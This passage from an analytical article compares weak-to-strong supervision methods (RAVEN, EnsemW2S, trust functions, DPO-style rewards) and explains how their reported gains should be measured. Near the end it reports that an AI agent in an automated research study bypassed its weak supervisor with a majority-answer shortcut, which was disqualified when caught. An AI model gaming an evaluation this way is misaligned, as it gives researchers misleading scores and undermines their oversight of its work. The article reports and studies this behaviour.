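This is the same cross-entropy as before, so the weight updates carry over unchanged. The student can be a reward model that outputs r directly, or it can be the chatbot itself. For the second case, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to calculate a reward from the chatbot's own probabilities:

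r(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x))

The formula leaves out a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses are compared. Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability for a fixed copy of the chatbot from before preference training, and β controls how closely the chatbot stays to that copy. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, without a separate reward model.

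Blending the supervisors' probabilities is safer than blending their raw rewards. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so a reward model could add 10 to its reward for every response to a prompt without changing any of its preferences. Such constants cancel out of the probabilities. With raw rewards, Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to their training loss to keep the rewards comparable, because otherwise a median across models would have been meaningless.

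Models that judge preferences can still make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of five reward models worked better than single ones, especially when the five came from different pretraining runs. But in one of their examples, every model in the group gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate on one preference dataset. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and together the three provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. Combining six leading models with five small open ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

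## What the experiments show and where they stop

According to an unconfirmed account, Jeon, Brbić and colleagues tested RAVEN on image classification, text classification and preference alignment. It reportedly beat alternative methods by more than 30% on out-of-distribution tasks, matched or outperformed them on in-distribution tasks, and gave higher weights to more accurate supervisors.

A gain of "more than 30%" could mean very different things. Suppose the supervisor scores 50%, the strong ceiling is 80%, and a rival method's student scores 56%, which is a PGR of 0.2. RAVEN's student would score about 73% if accuracy rose by 30% in relative terms, 86% if accuracy rose by 30 percentage points, 65% if PGR rose by 0.3, and about 58% if PGR rose by 30% in relative terms.

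The choice of baseline also matters. If naive training leaves the student at 40%, a 30% relative gain takes it to 52%. That would undo most of the damage from naive training, but the student would barely beat its supervisor. RAVEN should therefore also be compared with its best single supervisor and with a plain average of all its supervisors. Isolating the benefit of learned weights requires comparing RAVEN with a student trained on the same supervisors with equal weights.

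Experiments on related methods give some idea of what each part of RAVEN could contribute.

### Several supervisors or better weights

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, trained a strong student on the combined labels of several weak supervisors. They adapted AdaBoost, an older technique that trains models one after another, with each new model concentrating on the examples that the previous ones got wrong. Each supervisor's vote has the weight:

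α = log((1 − ε) ÷ ε) − log((1 − ε_pre) ÷ ε_pre)

ε is the supervisor's error rate per token (a word or part of a word) on the training answers. Tokens that earlier supervisors got wrong count more. ε_pre is the error rate of the same model before fine-tuning. If ε_pre is 50%, the second term is zero, so a supervisor with a 20% error rate gets a weight of 1.39 and one with 40% gets 0.41.

These weights come from true labels on familiar data, whereas RAVEN has to find its weights on unfamiliar data. In the main test of distribution shift, the supervisors trained on easy questions and labeled hard ones for the student. The supervisors were up to five versions of Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives accuracies on school science questions (ARC), questions about how one quantity affects another (QuaRTz) and multiple-choice mathematics.

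| Test | One supervisor | Ensemble of supervisors | Student of one supervisor | Student of the ensemble | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, no shift | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| ARC, easy to hard | 43.0% | 45.8% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| QuaRTz, no shift | 81.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| QuaRTz, easy to hard | 81.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Mathematics, no shift | 61.7% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
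| Mathematics, easy to hard | 33.0% | 37.0% | 55.9% | 59.7% | 60.9% |

The ensemble's student did better than the single supervisor's student in every row, but when PGR is measured from the single supervisor's accuracy, the ensemble raised it less under distribution shift. On ARC, PGR rose from 0.51 to 0.87 without a shift and from 0.29 to 0.45 with one. The gains without and with a shift were 0.42 and 0.37 on QuaRTz, and 0.51 and 0.14 on mathematics. On mathematics, the single supervisor's student had already recovered 82% of the gap on the hard questions, which left little room for improvement.

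PGR also overstates the gain from an ensemble method if the gap is measured from a single supervisor. On the hard ARC questions, the ensemble scored 45.8%, and the larger student model improved on that by less than a point. Measured from the ensemble's score, the PGR on those questions falls from 0.45 to 0.17. If RAVEN's results use PGR, interpreting them also requires knowing which supervisor, or combination of supervisors, was the baseline.

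None of the students in the table did worse than its supervisor, so the failure RAVEN is meant to fix did not occur. One likely reason is that Agrawal and colleagues also gave the student the easy questions with their true labels, whereas a student in RAVEN's setting has only weak labels. The gains are a few points at most, and the scores have no error bars.

Most importantly for RAVEN, the table compares a weighted ensemble with a single supervisor, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the weights, how much from having several supervisors, and how much from training the later ones on the earlier ones' mistakes. It does show that a method using weights learned on familiar data can achieve some gain under a moderate shift. RAVEN's harder way of finding weights would have to improve on that gain.

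Using several supervisors also takes more compute. When the label is a single class, each supervisor runs once per example, so five supervisors need five times as much compute as one, though all of them are small. Generating answers is slower because the supervisors vote on one token at a time, and each must process the chosen token before the next vote. Agrawal and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with testing only ordinary fine-tuning and not reward models.

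### Learning from agreement

RAVEN appears to start with the examples on which its supervisors agree. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested a crude version of this idea as a baseline in a different study, *Trust Functions*. They trained students only on questions that two independent weak supervisors answered the same way, and compared them with students trained on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels. They averaged the scores over five sets of multiple-choice questions.

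Agreement raised accuracy more for larger OLMo2 students, by 0.2 points at 1 billion parameters, 1.6 at 7 billion and 2.0 at 13 billion. It made almost no difference for the two smallest Qwen3 students and lowered accuracy by about a point for the three largest. Mostly correct labels are therefore not always better training data than a random sample with more mistakes.

A possible reason is that weak models agree mainly on easy questions, from which a strong student learns little. A separate test on chess puzzles fits this explanation. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose easier puzzles for the student while keeping the share of wrong labels about the same. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 24.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student but fell from 38.1% to 35.9% for a 14-billion-parameter one. RAVEN avoids part of this problem if it later brings in the examples on which the weak models disagree. Still,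 an ablation of the starting phase on one small student would be weak evidence about larger ones.

Their own method needs only one supervisor. A trust function is a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate the probability that its answer is correct. It is trained on questions with known answers from one dataset, then scores the supervisor's answers to questions from another. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, about 98% of the selected answers were correct on the general-knowledge questions, although the supervisor scored 52.6% on the tests.

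Students trained on trust-filtered labels came close to students trained on true labels. The difference was not statistically significant in five of eight cases, and in one case the trust-filtered student was significantly better. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student reached 80.9% accuracy with trust filtering, compared with 76.7% with filtering by agreement between two supervisors, 74.7% with random weak labels and 81.2% with true labels.

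These results seriously challenge the idea that distribution shift requires several supervisors. Unlike a single weight per supervisor, a trust function can keep a poor supervisor's good answers and discard the rest. But it depends on the supervisor's activations showing the same signs of error after the shift. That held between sets of multiple-choice questions, but much less well when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A method like RAVEN doesn't need access to activations, so it could in principle use human supervisors too.

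The same experiment shows how much of a student's score can come from its ability before fine-tuning. The OLMo2 student scored 73.8% before any fine-tuning, far above its supervisor's 43.1%. Fine-tuning on random weak labels raised its score to 74.7%, a PGR of 0.83. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measured the gap between the student's score before fine-tuning and its score after training on true labels, and the weak labels recovered only 12% of that gap. A high PGR for RAVEN would be much more persuasive if it were reported with the same student's score before fine-tuning.

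### Whether accurate supervisors deserve more weight

Giving more weight to more accurate supervisors may not always help RAVEN. Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that this can be the wrong goal, at least for simple students. Their student is a linear model trained with a squared-error loss, such as a classifier on top of frozen features. The student copies the supervisor errors that its own features can represent and filters out the others.

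For two supervisors whose errors are uncorrelated, both before and after this filtering, the basic version of their result is:

student's error = floor + w₁² r₁ + w₂² r₂

The floor is the error the student would have with true labels, the w's are the supervisors' weights, and r is the part of each supervisor's squared error that the student can represent. Suppose the first supervisor has a squared error of 1, all of which the student can represent (r = 1), and the second has a squared error of 4, of which the student can represent only a small part (r = 0.1). Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the most accurate blend of the two supervisors, but they add 0.64 to the student's error. The best weights for the student are about 0.09 and 0.91, which heavily favor the less accurate supervisor and add only 0.09.

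A rule that weights supervisors by their agreement with the student would tend to favour the first supervisor here, because the student can reproduce that supervisor's mistakes.

Li and Cai also proved that unlabeled data can't determine the best weights in general. They constructed two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the trained students are identical, and only the true labels differ. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and the reverse in the other. No method without access to the true labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss than equal weights give. RAVEN could do better only if something else, such as the student's pretraining, makes one of the two sets of labels more plausible.

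A few true labels can help a lot, however. In this setting, the average loss from choosing imperfect weights shrinks in proportion to (m − 1) ÷ n or faster, where m is the number of supervisors and n the number of true labels. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the student, because the number of unknown quantities to estimate is set by the number of supervisors. With four supervisors, there are at most three.

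All of this is theory with simulated data, and fine-tuning a large network is not linear. When Li and Cai generated supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, but they do not establish how often real supervisors behave this way. The result is still a good reason to judge learned weights by the student's accuracy rather than by whether they match the supervisors' accuracy.

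### New tasks and shifted data

Anthropic's 2026 study, in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods, did not test RAVEN. Its four human-tuned baselines were naive training, training on confident labels only, a method that draws labels from the strong model without a supervisor, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one. Its headline PGR of 0.97 was measured on chat preferences, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base.

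The study involves two kinds of generalization that are easy to confuse. Researchers can apply a trained student to data unlike its training data, or they can use a method developed on one task to train a new student on another.

Wen and colleagues trained on two collections of rated chatbot replies, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and included questions from two other benchmarks in the final test. The PGR covers both the familiar and the new test data. But the supervisor labeled the same kind of data it had trained on, so the experiment tested only the student under distribution shift. RAVEN is meant for cases where the shift also affects the supervisor's labels.

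The researchers obtained PGRs of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding by keeping the method, adjusting its settings and training new students on the new tasks. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers from before training, which were much worse for code. If RAVEN uses the student's prior knowledge to choose between supervisors, it may have the same weakness on tasks the student barely understands.

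The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 points the same way. Anthropic describes the method used there as the agents' most effective one, but according to the full write-up it was a different method, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. It first measures which answer the untrained strong model favours, then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on examples of that kind, and combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor says "no". If the supervisor says "no" to 40% of true yeses and 70% of true noes, the corrected probability of "yes" is:

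(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.70

The student trains on a label of 0.70 in favour of "yes", despite the supervisor's answer. On Anthropic's production data, Sonnet 4's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they measured those preferences only with a forced choice between A and B, without letting the model reason first. The experiment tested one idea with a simple scoring method, so the lack of a significant gain is weak evidence against weak-to-strong training at that scale. In a later project on ten alignment failures, such as deception, Anthropic found that methods developed by Claude still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, though this was not weak-to-strong training.

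Good results on shifted test data can also be misleading. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and used this to bypass the supervisor. Shortcuts of this kind in mathematics and coding also worked on the out-of-distribution tests, because the new data had the same patterns. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. A high score for RAVEN on a new dataset would likewise be more convincing if the datasets differed in the patterns a shortcut could exploit.

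### Tasks that nobody can grade

All these experiments use tasks with known answers, which researchers can use to choose a method's settings as well as to score it. A method like RAVEN has several settings, such as how long to train on agreed examples and how quickly to change the weights. Choosing them with true answers from the new data would use information the method is supposed to do without. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true answers many times during development, but they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. RAVEN would need a similar safeguard, such as fixing its settings before anyone looks at the true answers from the new data.

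Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the deeper problem is measurement on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that an AI system is safe. Researchers can train a model on a similar task that they can grade, but they can't directly measure whether the skill carries over, because that would require reliably grading the original task.

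The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the shift between training and use as the smaller worry, partly because developers can keep training a model on the data it receives in use. This argument is convincing when someone can label those data well. In RAVEN's setting, the new labels would come from supervisors that are also working with unfamiliar data, so continued training could just as well reinforce their mistakes.

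Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more realistic test, using tasks that experts can judge reliably and non-experts can't. To test RAVEN this way, several non-experts could label the training examples while experts grade the student. The labels would then contain human mistakes, as they would in the real problem. The experts would still know the answers, so this experiment wouldn't cover the superhuman case.
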